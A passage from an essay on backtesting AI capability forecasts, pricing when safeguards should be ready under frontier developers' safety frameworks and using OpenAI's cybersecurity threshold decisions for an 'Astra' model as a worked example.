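A replay also needs a rule for what each forecast would have led people to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that have published safety commitments for what they will do if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capabilities needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capabilities needs them during development too, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

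These rules specify an action, but they respond to test results instead of forecasts. To connect them to a forecast, the tester can ask when the company should have the safeguards ready. Suppose that each month of readiness before they are needed costs $a$, and each month of delay after that costs $b$. The cheapest plan on average is to be ready by the date $R$ for which

$$P(\text{model reaches the threshold before } R) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

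If early readiness costs 2 a month and delay costs 10, the right-hand side is 2/12, or about 17%. The company should be ready by the date when the forecaster gives a 17% chance that a model will already have reached the threshold. The forecaster's median date would be too late, because being late costs five times as much as being early.

OpenAI's progress through its cybersecurity levels could be a first case. It treated a released model as High in February 2026, decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and confirmed this on 1 September. A tester could give forecasters the public record as it stood in February, ask them for a range of dates when OpenAI would reach the Critical level, and use the formula to set a date for stronger safeguards to be ready. If the formula gave 7 June, the safeguards would have been ready two months before OpenAI needed them, at a cost of 4. If it gave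 7 October, they would have been two months late, at a cost of 20. One case can show only how the method works, so the tester would need to repeat the test for other developers, other thresholds and periods in which nobody reached a threshold.

What a company does may differ from its written rule. OpenAI continued some of Astra's training and testing under stricter controls while it strengthened its safeguards. Pricing this period as a complete halt would therefore overstate its cost.

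Companies also change their rules. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and split model autonomy into several parts. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful to control, but weakened this commitment in February 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes another revision of OpenAI's framework. A replay should use the version of the rules in force on the cutoff date, and a forecaster looking a year ahead should also estimate the chance that the company will drop the rule.

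Some newer rules leave fewer decisions that a forecast could change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Under such a rule, a forecast could change only how early developers start or how much evidence they gather. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that its new requirements slow down model releases. The relevant delay is now the one caused by a permanent policy, and forecasts of individual risks can reduce it only if the company allows lighter checks when the risk is low.

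Published work provides several parts of a costed backtest of AI forecasts. Epoch AI graded the survey's accuracy but did not price any decisions, and OpenAI's replay measured how quickly an alert would have come but not what it would have saved. Forethought's proposal to test forecasting tools on historical data leaves out the cost of acting on the forecasts. Thomas and colleagues came closest by testing whether forecasts led to a better choice of model, but they measured the benefit in accuracy instead of money. Developers could supply the missing prices by recording, before each major release, the forecast, the action they would take at each probability and what they expect that action to cost.
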